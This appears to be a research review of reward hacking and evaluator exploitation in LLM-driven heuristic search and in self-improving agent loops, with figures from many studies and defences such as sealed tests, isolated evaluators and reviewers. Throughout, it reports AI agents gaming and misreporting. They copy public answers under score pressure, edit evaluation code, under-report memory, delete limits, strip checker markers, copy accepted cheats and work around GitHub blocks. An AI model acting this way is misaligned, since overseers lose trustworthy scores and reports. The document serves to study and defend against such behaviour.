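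| | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Speed up 43 small programs for graphics chips | Write heuristics for 10 AtCoder contest problems |
| Public score | Speed of the small program alone | Results on a limited set of test cases |
| Private score | Speed of training a whole neural network with it | Results on the full hidden set |
| Public gain without a private gain | 73.8% | 46.8% |

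The study calls every such case reward hacking, whether or not the agent cheats. In the ALE-Bench experiment, the study describes reward hacking as overfitting to the public test cases.

On KernelBench, the private test is also a different and more complex task. A program can become faster without noticeably speeding up the training around it. If an operation takes 5% of the training time, making it 1.2 times as fast saves less than 1% of that time, which measurement noise could easily hide. The 73.8% figure is therefore better evidence of how often local gains fail to help the whole system than of how often agents cheat.

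The study also reports that reward hacking on KernelBench rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Its main text describes these figures as the gap between success on the public and private tasks. According to the researchers, the rise occurs because agents find most of the real improvements early, and later steps increasingly select changes that help only the public score.

That is plausible, but the figures could also rise simply because more programs achieve some public gain as the search continues. Even if a fixed share of those gains failed to carry over, the number of failures would increase. A better test would follow only the programs that had already made a public gain and check whether their later gains were less likely to carry over.

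*SpecBench* covers larger programs, such as databases and compilers. Its visible tests check features one at a time, and its hidden tests combine them. More search did not reliably close the gap between the visible and hidden test scores. Keeping the champion did not prevent the gap either. Of the three search methods, it produced the largest gap with Codex, while a tree search produced the largest with the coding agent OpenCode.

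Some evidence points the other way. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) applied the KernelBench test to successive versions of an agent that rewrote its own scaffold, using 38 held-out combinations of program and training setting. Later versions had fewer false gains, although the loop had never selected for this. The experiment doesn't identify which changes were responsible. It also doesn't test whether a longer search by the same agent produces more false gains, which could be true even if better agents produce fewer.

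### Asking the agent to check itself

The Weco researchers also tried having the model review its search history for signs of reward hacking. In some versions the review happened at random after a step, and in another it followed every new best score. The table gives the share of runs with a public gain but no private gain:

| When the model reviewed its work | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
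| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviews after 15% of steps seem to help on KernelBench, but those after 10% or 20% don't, and it is hard to see why only such a narrow range of frequencies would work. Reviewing every new best score gave the best result on KernelBench and the worst on ALE-Bench. An engineer would need separate tests before relying on this method, especially because the model still has only the public score to guide its next change.

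### What happens when the agent can read the test?

An evaluator's code shows how the score is calculated, but it may also contain the test cases. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of access to this code. The task was to write a filter that removes noise from a changing signal, and the original evaluator used five fixed signals.

They tested their own system, EvoTrias, and two versions of CORAL, which runs a search with one or four coding agents. Each system had three runs with access to the evaluator's code and three without. Ai and colleagues then tested the final programs on 25 new signals of the original five kinds, and on 20 signals that included five new kinds and several new types of noise:

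| System | Access to the code | Original signals | New signals, same kinds | Wider range of signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL, one agent | Yes | 0.793 | 0.750 | 0.705 |
| CORAL, one agent | No | 0.664 | 0.646 | 0.639 |
| CORAL, four agents | Yes | 0.789 | 0.756 | 0.711 |
| CORAL, four agents | No | 0.708 | 0.716 | 0.731 |
| EvoTrias | Yes | 0.803 | 0.745 | 0.721 |
| EvoTrias | No | 0.733 | 0.732 | 0.741 |

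Access raised the average score by 0.093 on the original signals, 0.052 on new signals of the same kinds, and only 0.009 on the wider range. Almost half of the gain therefore depended on the five original signals, and most of the rest depended on the kinds of signal and noise in the original test.

One program shows how this happened. It sorted each input into one of the five original kinds and applied settings that the agent had tuned to the evaluator's fixed seeds, according to a comment in the code. It also had a separate method for signals shorter than 500 points, although the original test had no signals that short. The program scored 0.809 on the original signals and 0.688 on the wider range. A program from a run without access estimated the noise and smoothness of each signal from the signal itself. It scored 0.719 on the original signals and 0.730 on the wider range.

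Some of the information in the evaluator was useful. With access to it, the single-agent version of CORAL still did 0.066 better on the wider range, while the other two systems did 0.020 worse. With three runs per setting, those smaller differences could be luck. An engineer can keep much of the benefit by explaining the objective, limits and scoring rule to the agent while hiding the test cases, which is roughly what EvoTrias normally does.

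On a circle-packing task, access changed the score by less than 1%. The aim was to find one good arrangement of 26 circles, so the researchers wanted the program to fit that single case.

### Designing the final test

A sealed final test is the most direct check. The loop never receives its results, and the engineer runs it once, after choosing the heuristic. In the example with 100 candidates, 100 sealed episodes would measure the winner's true average to within about 2 points most of the time. If a disappointing result leads the engineer to resume the search, those episodes have become a validation set, and the next final test needs new ones.

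Testing candidates on fresh instances during the search, as Li and Li do with new seeds for every candidate, keeps the agents from tuning a policy to a few fixed runs. However, the highest of many averages is still likely to be a lucky one, and using different seeds for each candidate makes comparisons less precise. A reasonable compromise is to use the same seeds for all candidates in a round, including the champion, and change them for the next round.

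Testing in two stages reduces the number of episodes needed. The loop could run 100 candidates for four episodes each, then run the best ten for 60 new episodes each and choose the winner by the new scores alone. If the candidates are equally good, the winner's expected excess is about 2 points. Running 100 episodes for every candidate would give a slightly larger excess and take 10,000 episodes instead of 1,000.

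The final test should also remove patterns that a rule could use as shortcuts. In the original signal test, each kind of signal had its own length, every case used the same window size (the number of points the filter uses at a time), and all the noise was the same type. Ai and colleagues varied all three in their wider test. New seeds alone would not have changed the window size or the type of noise, so a rule that depended on them could still have done well.

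Some weaknesses appear only in the kinds of cases that the development tests left out. Zhao and colleagues examined a C compiler that people had developed with AI and checked against a large test suite. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests in *SpecBench* but only 83.3% of the hidden ones. It handled almost all valid programs correctly but accepted many invalid ones, because the development suite had no tests for rejecting them. A scheduler could have a similar weakness if its simulator never included a machine failure.

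### What hidden validation adds in EvoPolicyGym

A search also needs a fair way to choose which of its programs to submit to the final test. *EvoPolicyGym* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark inspired by Weng's experiments, has one built in. A coding agent writes policies for 16 tasks, including driving, walking and finding keys in a maze. It gets 128 training episodes per task and can see their scores and traces.

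When the agent has used its budget, the server runs every working version the agent submitted on 16 hidden validation cases. It then runs the version with the highest average on 32 other hidden cases to produce the reported score. The agent sees none of these cases or their results during the search.

The hidden validation lets the server choose a good earlier version if the agent's last few edits suit only the training episodes. The agent never receives the validation scores, so it can't adapt its code to them.

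The 32 final cases are necessary because the version with the best validation score may also have been lucky. With 20 equally good versions and a standard deviation of 10 points per episode, the best average over 16 cases would be about 4.7 points too high. In a task with a two-legged walker, GPT-5.5's best validation score was 271, but the chosen policy scored 248.9 on the final cases. The drop could be due to luck or to harder final cases.

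Wang and colleagues don't report how the agents would have done if the server had chosen versions by their training scores, so the benefit of hidden validation is hard to measure. Each agent also had only one run per task, so the final cases test only the policy from that run, and another run might produce a much better or worse one. The hidden cases can also become a less reliable test if developers keep adjusting their agents in response to the published scores.

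### Does simpler code generalise better?

Cheng and colleagues recommend penalizing long programs to discourage rules written for particular cases. There are fewer short programs than long ones, so a search limited to short programs has fewer chances of finding one that fits the test by luck.

The evidence comes from repairing network measurements that contain errors. OpenEvolve's 174-line program worked better on noisy data than GEPA's 868-line program. But the two frameworks also differ in how they choose and edit programs, so code length may not be the cause.

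In bin packing, Herrmann and Pallez found that FunSearch's rule for the standard datasets contained ten lines that never affected where an item went. They also replaced the rule's detailed scores with best-fit for very tight gaps and first-fit for large ones. This simpler rule used the same number of bins as FunSearch's in 68.8% of the tests, and the difference was always less than two bins, so most of the extra detail was unnecessary. The two-threshold rule described earlier is an adjustable version of this simpler rule.

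However, short code is not always general. In the earlier two-sequence example, a single line that checked whether the second item was a 7 fit the benchmark. A length penalty can also remove a rare case that the heuristic needs. It makes most sense to simplify a rule and then test both versions on new instances.

### Evolving the instances against the solver

Another way to expose a narrow rule is to keep looking for instances on which it fails. Ke, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery*, automate this with a system called ASRO. It evolves solvers, which are heuristics, alongside generators, which are programs that produce random instances. For solver s and instance x, ASRO calculates

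gap(s, x) = (V(s, x) − v*(x)) / v*(x)

V is the cost of the solver's answer, and v* is a reference value, such as the lowest possible cost. The search for solvers is meant to reduce the average gap between V and v*, while the search for generators is meant to increase it.

ASRO keeps a pool of each kind of program. In every round, it tests all the solvers on all the generators and calculates the mix of generators that is hardest for the current solvers, and the mix of solvers that copes best with the current generators. A language model then evolves a new solver against that mix of generators and a new generator against that mix of solvers. Suppose the average gaps are:

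| | Generator 1 | Generator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Solver A | 2% | 10% |
| Solver B | 8% | 4% |

The hardest mix draws half its instances from each generator, which gives both solvers an average gap of 6%. Suppose ASRO then evolves solver C on this mix, with gaps of 3% on generator 1 and 5% on generator 2. Once C joins the pool, the hardest mix draws five-sixths of its instances from generator 2, where C does worse. ASRO therefore evolves later solvers on more of those instances, while the language model writes new generators. Keeping the old generators in the pool makes a new solver less likely to lose an earlier ability.

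Ke and colleagues tested ASRO on bin packing, the travelling salesman problem and delivery routes, with eight rounds of evolution. They compared it with Evolution of Heuristics, which used a fixed instance generator. ASRO's heuristics did better on all three problems and generalised better to different kinds of instance. Both methods used the same program search, so this is good evidence for changing the instances during a search.

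The hardest instances may never occur in practice, and a heuristic tuned to them could do worse on ordinary cases. ASRO reduces this risk by always drawing a small share of its training instances from a fixed generator. An engineer could draw that share from real workloads instead.

The reference value can also mislead the search. When ASRO can't confirm the fewest possible bins for an instance, it uses a lower bound instead. A generator can then raise its score by producing instances for which the bound is too low, even if the solver has used the fewest possible bins. The gap between the solver's result and the reference value therefore can't be the final measure of a heuristic. Ke and colleagues tested their heuristics on public bin-packing benchmarks from outside the game.

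## When does the loop exploit the evaluator?

Evaluator exploitation means raising the proxy score through a flaw in the evaluator or simulator. An ASRO generator does this when it scores well only because a reference value is too low. Unlike an overfitted heuristic, which does perform well on the scored instances, a heuristic that exploits the evaluator can score well without doing the task at all.

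The loop can exploit the evaluator in three ways. A model may accidentally write a program that benefits from a flaw in the evaluator, perhaps because of a bug. The search may then select that program for its high score and build later programs on it. Or an agent may notice the flaw and use it knowingly. The code can look the same in all three cases, but telling the agent not to cheat can only help with the last.

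### How selection finds a flaw

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an exploit that seems to have been accidental. The system evolves rules for choosing which parts of a long prompt a language model should keep in memory. One edit dropped the few characters of code that cut the list of kept items to the permitted length, so the program kept everything and got a very high score.

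If 1% of candidates contain a bug like this, a search with 100 candidates has a 63% chance of producing at least one. If the bug adds 5 points and legitimate edits add at most 1, the faulty program will probably become and remain the champion. Keeping a population of programs gives only limited protection. Under LEVI's selection rule with T at 1, 5 extra points make a program about 148 times as likely to become a parent as an otherwise equal one. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) warns that a single exploit can spread through the population this way and make the rest of the search meaningless.

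In the caching experiment behind Vulcan, the flaw was so common that the search could find it with little effort. Dwivedula and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write cache rules over 50 iterations. Each rule had to report how many bytes of bookkeeping data it stored per file, because that data takes up room in the cache. Some rules reported 16 bytes but used up to 40, so the simulator let in more files than would fit. For a rule that used 40, the simulator would count each 100-byte file as 116 bytes instead of 140 and hold about 21% too many files. With 4,096-byte files, the excess would be only 0.6%.

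The evaluator reported improvements of 3% to 5.1% over FIFO, a simple rule that removes the oldest file, but these gains were partly false. According to the paper's appendix, all fifty rules under-reported their memory use, while the main text says that several did, including the best. If all fifty did, there were no accurate rules for selection to reject, but it could still favour rules that under-reported by more. After the researchers corrected the reports by hand, the best rule beat FIFO by 1.2% to 13.66%. The top figure is higher after the correction, so the two ranges probably measure different things and can't show how much of the original gain was false.

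### Programs that skip the work

Cheng and colleagues found more drastic exploits. One program for balancing experts across chips scored high on balance by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. The researchers fixed this by requiring at least one copy of every expert. Another program, for copying data between clouds, cut the cost by 90% because it didn't send some of the data.

Another program, which assigned models to shared processors, deleted the variable that held the memory limit. It then caught the resulting error and continued without a limit. This looks deliberate, though a model rewriting a whole file could also drop a variable by mistake and add general error handling out of habit. A user of AlphaEvolve interviewed for *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* described a program that defined a new type of list and changed the meaning of its length.

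Finished code rarely shows whether the agent knowingly exploited the evaluator. The agent's written reasoning, which can be incomplete, and violations of explicit rules are better evidence.

### Pressure for a higher score

*Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether repeated demands for a better score lead agents to take shortcuts. It gave 13 coding agents 34 machine-learning tasks, such as predicting house prices. The agent's folder contained the correct answers to a public test. After each round, for up to 30 rounds, the agent received its public score and a request for a higher one. A private test with hidden answers measured real progress.

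In a preliminary experiment, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 exploited the public answers in all ten runs. Their public accuracy reached 100%, but their private accuracy stayed near 81%. In the main experiment, agents exploited the answers in 403 of 1,326 runs (30%), and at least once on every task. They mostly copied the answers or trained a model on them. The paper's conclusion gives the count as 462, but 403 is consistent with the paper's separate rates, which are 61.0% for GPT models, 27.3% for Claude models and very low for the rest.

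The true rate of exploitation may be somewhat higher. GPT-5.4 judged which rounds were exploitative, and on 214 rounds that humans also judged, it missed 15 exploits and wrongly flagged 2 other rounds.

It is less clear that the agents knew they were doing anything wrong, because the default instructions did not explicitly ban using the answers. Chen and colleagues tested different instructions with four agents on three tasks, for 12 runs per version. The agents exploited the evaluator in all 12 runs under the default instructions, in 9 when the prompt described the answers as held-out test data, and in 1 when it explicitly banned using them for training, tuning or prediction. In one run with the held-out description, Claude Opus 4.6 decided not to train on the answers but then copied them into its submission. Its public score was 1.00 and its private score was 0.01.

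The tone of the messages also seemed to affect how soon the first exploit came. It came after an average of 19.67 rounds with polite requests, 4.08 with impatient demands, and 12.17 with abusive messages, so harsher pressure doesn't always lead to earlier exploitation. Each average covers only 12 runs.

A ban is easy to add, but it doesn't always work. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces results from the evaluation group METR. Exploitation occurred in 80% of runs with METR's original prompt, 80% when the prompt said not to cheat, and 95% when it asked for methods that the task's designer probably intended. Chen and colleagues' ban may have worked better because it named the forbidden actions, though the models and tasks also differed.

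More capable models may need more supervision. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.77 between an agent's ability and its rate of exploitation after five rounds, and Ishibashi and colleagues also saw more exploits from more capable models. But Rogero describes the wider evidence as mixed, and more capable models exploited the tests less on *SpecBench*.

### Do agents copy exploits that scored well?

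If a loop shows the model an earlier program that contains an exploit, the model may copy it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied a similar situation with teams of coding agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions prohibited special cases for the tests and required agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified.

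The table gives the share of GPT-5.6 Luna agents that cheated to pass the faulty test. The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 7% |
| Teammates' honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
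| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, almost always rejecting it | 34% |

The acceptance label clearly encouraged copying, but many agents copied the code even after a rejection. Vaid suggests that agents take the label as permission and learn the method from the code. Other models reacted differently. Seeing one accepted cheat raised GPT-5.6 Terra's cheating rate from 17% to 58%, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

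A loop's archive resembles these team records, but its programs have high scores instead of acceptance labels. Vaid also presented an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, and 72 of 84 agents cheated. This is similar to a loop asking an agent to revise the highest-scoring program. An exploit could therefore spread through a loop even when the agent writes a new program instead of editing the old one.

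A heuristic can usually be improved honestly, but Vaid's problems had no honest way to pass every test. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments and used one model for most of them. In networks of 256 agents, where no cheat had an acceptance label, cheating spread on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second. The results are a good reason to expect some copying in a heuristic search, but we can't tell from them how common it would be.

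When a loop finds an exploit, it should probably reject the candidate and remove its code from later prompts. A short description of the broken rule, kept with the record of invalid attempts, could warn the agent without showing it how to break the rule. Vaid does not settle whether removing a rejected cheat stops it from spreading.

Starting a new conversation may also help. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, respectively. However, the new agent loses any useful context missing from the notes.

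### Vulcan's narrow interface

Another defence is to give the model less code to edit. In Vulcan, a developer writes a template that fixes which measurements the heuristic can read, when it decides and how the system carries out the decision. The model writes only the decision rule, in one of two forms. A Value function returns a single number, such as how much data to send before waiting for a reply. A Rank function gives each object a score, and fixed code sorts the objects and acts on the order. In a cache, for example, the fixed code removes the file with the lowest score.

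These functions can't store anything between decisions. To use past data, the model attaches "listeners", which are trusted library components that keep running averages, percentiles or recent values. One search produced this rule for choosing which pages of data to move into fast memory:

score = f × (1 + 0.55 × min(f / s, 2.5))

Both f and s are running averages of how often programs use the page, but f reacts to changes faster than s. Suppose f is 12 for two pages, while s is 8 for the first and 24 for the second. The first page scores 21.9 and the second 15.3, so the page whose use is rising moves first. On real hardware, the rule performed 14.2% better than ARMS, a published human design, on the workload used for the search, and matched it on the others.

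A rule like this can't under-report its memory or change the simulator's records, because it only chooses listeners and returns a number. In the earlier experiment where a coding agent could edit the cache code freely, four of its ten heuristics changed internal counters that they should only have read. Vulcan's interface prevents such errors, but a rule can still overfit or benefit from a mistake in the fixed simulator. The listeners also use memory, so the fixed code has to count that memory.

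The templates took 62 to 104 lines to write, and one cache template served 32 searches. The interface also limits what the model can express. For cloud jobs in several regions, one function decides whether to move a job and another decides where, so the first can't consider how attractive a particular region looks. The savings on this task were about 7% smaller than those from unrestricted search. In the single-region task, where Vulcan beat unrestricted search, removing the listeners cut its savings to about 38% of what they had been, so a narrow interface needs to give the model useful information.

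A simpler version of this defence keeps the existing program and lets the model change only marked sections. Cheng and colleagues found that exploits were more frequent and harder to spot when the model could rewrite whole files, though they give examples instead of counts. One example is the missing memory limit, which could have been prevented by keeping the variable outside the editable section. Cheng and colleagues recommend starting with small edits, although these produce less varied programs, and allowing full rewrites only when the search needs a different structure.

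### Measurements and checks outside the candidate

The simulator should measure each candidate's memory use, running time and cost instead of relying on the candidate's own reports. If the simulator had counted the bytes that each cache rule allocated, a wrong report would not have affected the score. Measuring these quantities requires extra code and may slow each test, but it protects against both accidental and deliberate false reports.

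Correctness checks test requirements that must hold for the score to be meaningful. An engineer can often find these by asking what must stay the same or within a limit. For example, every expert must still have a place, all the data must arrive, and the files in a cache must fit within its capacity. Poudel and colleagues now require a rule to keep exactly the permitted number of items, with no duplicates, and treat any violation as invalid. Rules that keep whole blocks of text can't always match the exact number, so they need a looser check.

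But someone has to think of the requirement. Cheng and colleagues added theirs after seeing the exploit, as did Poudel and colleagues. The AlphaEvolve team collected common exploits in a prompt for an AI critic, which reviews a user's evaluator before the search starts. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that the critic was good at finding those common flaws, but new exploits still often appeared during the search. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design classifiers that read a model's internal activity. It also reports unintentional exploits, and says that building a good evaluator took a lot of extra work.

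### Isolating the evaluator

None of these checks help if the agent can edit the code that runs them. Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, tested two protections on three machine-learning tasks. One calculated the score with a clean copy of the evaluator outside the agent's folder. The other blocked access to the test data during training. They first ran scripted attacks, which tried both to change the evaluator and to read the test data:

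| Protection | Attacks on the evaluator that succeeded | Attempts to use test data that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Clean evaluator only | 0% | 100% |
| Blocked test data only | 100% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 0% |

Each row was the same for both language models, with 120 runs per model, so each protection worked but neither could replace the other. When Atinafu and Cohen let agents work without scripted attacks, the agents changed the evaluation code in about half of the runs and never tried to read the test data. The clean evaluator stopped these changes from affecting the score, but the median run took 25% to 31% longer. Some of the changes may have been mistakes, because the agents used small models (TinyLlama and a version of Qwen) and the count includes any edit to the evaluation script.

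Isolation can leave some results visible to the agent. In *Evo-Bench* (2026), an agent that improves another agent's scaffold can read traces, scores and even expected answers, but can write only to its own workspace and the scaffold. The scoring code and iteration count stay outside both. This makes the score hard to tamper with, but the agent can still overfit to the answers it sees, as some agents did in Ai and colleagues' experiment when they could read the test.

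Very capable agents may also look for ways around the barrier. Rogero describes agents that looked for workarounds when developers blocked some of their actions on GitHub. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked outside computer systems, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests. An isolated evaluator therefore also needs strict limits on the agent's network access, though these may block documentation and tools the agent could use legitimately.

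### Google's advice for AlphaEvolve

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* lists three risks for AlphaEvolve users and suggests a response to each:

| Risk | Advice |
|---|---|
| The search improves one part of a combined score and ignores the others | Reduce that part's weight, which may take two or three trial runs |
| The search accepts a penalty for breaking a constraint | Raise the penalty substantially and, if necessary, state that violations make a solution invalid |
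| Programs exploit the evaluator, for example through rounding errors or leaked test data | Use fixed random seeds and test the winners on held-out data |

The first two are mostly problems of score design, though a hard limit still needs a validity check, as in the steel-mill example. Fixed seeds make a suspicious result easier to reproduce, but they make the held-out test essential.

Google Cloud also recommends several automatic checks. One scans the program for functions that could run hidden code or inspect the evaluator. Another confirms that the code outside the editable section hasn't changed. These checks take little compute, but a banned function may sometimes have a legitimate use.

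A third check runs the program twice on the same input and compares the outputs. This catches programs that benefit from uncontrolled randomness but misses deterministic exploits. A heuristic that needs random choices can still pass if it takes its seed from the evaluator. Google also suggests checking programs that finish within microseconds, since they may contain stored answers. Some simple heuristics are that fast, so a short runtime should prompt a review rather than an automatic rejection.

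Finally, Google recommends putting the scoring code in a separate file that the model can't see, which is close to what EvoTrias does. The guidance gives no figures on how well any of these measures work.

### Reviewing sudden gains

A sudden jump in the score is a good reason to read the program and rerun it with a different evaluator. If the cost of copying data falls by 90%, for example, an engineer should check whether all the data arrived. But the cache rules' gains of 3% to 5.1% would have looked like normal progress, so an engineer can't review only the large jumps.

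Reviewing every new champion is usually practical. If 100 candidates arrive in random order of quality, only about five will set a new record, although a search that keeps improving will produce more. A loop that picks parents from an archive needs to review more than the champions, because an exploit can be passed on to new candidates without having the top score. Ishibashi and colleagues' system, Vesper, has a separate agent review each candidate after scoring and excludes any exploits it finds from the pool of parents. This adds an agent session for every candidate that reaches the review.

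AI reviewers seem fairly good at recognising exploits when they look for them. Vaid's reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, and Chen and colleagues' judge agreed with people on 92.1% of the rounds they compared. The shortcuts in both cases were relatively obvious. A wrong memory figure in a long cache program would probably be harder to spot, and measuring memory use directly would catch it more reliably.

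## Can the loop improve the agent that runs it?

In the loops described so far, the heuristic changes and the agent that writes it stays the same. But an agent also consists of code, text and a trained model, and a loop can change any of these:

| What changes | How the loop scores a change |
|---|---|
| The scaffold, including the procedure that searches for programs | It runs the new scaffold on a set of tasks and averages the results |
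| The written instructions | It compares the same model's results with and without the new text |
| The model's weights | It rewards each answer according to how well the heuristic in it performs |

These scores measure how well the agent does its tasks. They don't directly measure the improver, the part of the agent that proposes changes. For example, an agent might learn that bin-packing rules should avoid small gaps. It would then write better bin-packing rules but be no better at rewriting its own scaffold.

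The difference matters because it determines whether progress can speed up. Suppose the first round of changes adds g points to a score with no upper limit, and each later round adds r times as much as the one before. After n rounds, the total gain is

g × (1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹)

If g is 10, ten rounds add about 20 points when r is 0.5, 100 when r is 1, and 159 when r is 1.1. A better tool or a faster program can be very useful, but it is a one-time gain if it doesn't make the next round more productive. Gains compound only when better agents also become better improvers. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a research roadmap, makes a similar distinction by sorting benchmarks by whether the model, scaffold, environment or improver gets better.

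### The Self-Taught Optimizer

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started with a short program called the seed improver. It asks a language model for several better versions of a program, scores them and returns the best. The improver is also a program, so it can work on its own code:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

Iₜ is the improver after round t, and L is the language model, whose weights stay fixed. The score û is the average quality of the programs an improver produces for a set of tasks.

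The main task was to work out a hidden rule from strings of ten bits, some with wrong labels. With GPT-4, the seed improver's programs scored about 61%, and the average score on new instances rose over the first three rounds. GPT-4 added well-known search methods to the improver, such as genetic algorithms and simulated annealing. One of the better improvers also beat the seed on five other tasks without further changes. The score rose from 21.2% to 75.1% for finding solutions to logical formulas, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% for an assignment problem.

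Weaker models made their improvers worse on average. Only 12% of the runs with GPT-3.5 gained at least 3%. In one case, GPT-3.5 proposed replacing text at random, with a small probability for each line. This did little harm to short task programs but damaged the longer improver, so an improver can do well on its tasks and still ruin its own code. If each line had a 1% chance of breaking, a 10-line program would stay intact 90% of the time, and a 100-line improver only 37%.

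The loop also produced programs that exploited flaws in the evaluator. One program returned its predictions in the wrong format, and the scoring code reported an accuracy of over 1,000%. When Zelikman and colleagues didn't enforce the limits on model calls, programs that ignored the limits scored higher and the loop selected them. In a separate test, 0.42% of GPT-4's 10,000 proposed improvers contained code that would run outside a restricted environment, and a warning did not lower the rate. An exploit is more serious here than in an ordinary heuristic because a faulty improver writes the next improver.

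### MoH and the search procedure

A later system, MoH, uses the same idea to design heuristics. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Heuristic Generation Through LLMs with Meta-Optimization*, gave it two loops. In the inner loop, a search procedure writes heuristics for several tasks. The outer loop writes new search procedures and scores each procedure I by the best heuristics it finds:

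U(I) = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + w_N U_N

Uᵢ is the score of the best heuristic for task i, and the weight wᵢ is proportional to the problem's size. With travelling salesman tasks of 20, 50, 100 and 200 cities, the largest task gets 54% of the weight. The procedure with the highest total then writes the next group of procedures. MoH therefore chooses a procedure for how well it finds heuristics, but also uses it for the different job of writing search procedures.

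Shi and colleagues gave MoH and five other systems the same model, GPT-4o mini, and 1,000 heuristic evaluations each. The table shows how far the results were from the reference solutions, using each system's best heuristic from three runs:

| Test | MoH | Best of the other systems |
|---|---|---|
| Building tours of 1,000 cities | 15.05% | 16.06% |
| Improving tours of 1,000 cities with a basic local search | 1.48% | 2.66% |
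| Improving them with a stronger local search | 1.36% | 1.39% |
| Online bin packing, average over 15 settings | 0.45% | 0.68% |

These heuristics worked well on problems much larger than those used in the searches, which had at most 200 cities. MoH's advantage nearly disappeared when the local search was already strong. A more advanced model didn't necessarily help. With the basic local search, the average gap at 1,000 cities was larger with o1-mini (2.12%) than with GPT-4o mini (1.71%).

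These comparisons show that MoH is a good way to find heuristics, but they don't isolate the effect of rewriting the search procedure, because the systems differ in too many other ways. A more direct control would keep MoH's first search procedure throughout, with the same budget.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) ran a control of this kind on a system that rewrites a coding agent. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The new version joins the archive if it can still edit code.

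On SWE-bench, a set of real bug-fixing tasks, the share solved rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. Scores dropped twice along the line of agents leading to the SWE-bench winner, so a loop that keeps only the best agent so far could have missed it.

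In one control, the original agent wrote all the new versions. Scores rose at first, but the gains soon tapered off, and the full system finished ahead on both benchmarks. This suggests that the rewritten agents were also better at rewriting agents. A second control had no archive, so each new version started from the latest working one. It also did worse than the full system, because one bad edit made later improvements harder.

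Many of the changes worked with other models. The system had used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for SWE-bench. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead, the final scaffold solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19% for the original. With o3-mini, the final scaffold solved 33% and the original 23%. The changes transferred unevenly between benchmarks. The agent evolved on SWE-bench raised the Polyglot score from 14.2% to 28.9%, while the one evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20% to 24.5%.

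Zhang and colleagues also tried to evolve an agent that would not falsely report having used a tool. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the checker used to detect false reports.

### Testing the improver separately

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at modifying itself. This is plausible when the task is coding, because editing an agent is also coding. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, tested what happens with other tasks. They measured the improver with

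imp@k = test score of the best of k new agents − test score of the starting agent

The improver stays fixed while it produces the k agents, so the result depends on how good it already is.

The researchers first adapted the Darwin Gödel Machine by hand to two new tasks, predicting whether a conference would accept a paper and designing rewards for a simulated robot. Its agents became much better at both. The researchers then used those agents to improve a different agent, which graded solutions to math olympiad problems. The improvement after 50 attempts was about zero, so the agents had learned their tasks without becoming better at improving agents in general.

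In the newer system, the agent can also edit its improver, the code that decides what to change. Improvers evolved this way on the same two tasks did produce much better agents for grading, and a control experiment showed that nearly all of the benefit came from the improver rather than the task code that came with it. The evolved improvers had added features such as a lasting memory and a record of how each version performed.

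The starting agent scored zero at grading because its answers were in the wrong format, so fixing the format alone could have raised the score a lot and may explain part of this result. On the coding tasks, where the original system's assumption is reasonable, the editable improver brought no clear advantage. The newer system rose from 8.4% to 26.7% on Polyglot, while the Darwin Gödel Machine rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their experiments do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

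Another way to judge an improver is by its descendants. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a score for an agent's whole line of descendants. This score could favour an agent that has mediocre results but tends to produce good descendants, though the search must first create and test some of them.

### Turning practice into 197 words

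Instructions are easier to move between models than scaffolds. In *Code-to-Harness* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2026), an agent practised by writing programs, then summarised what it had learned as text. The task was to find the lowest point of an unknown function of eight inputs with 20 evaluations. The score was regret, the lowest value found minus the true minimum.

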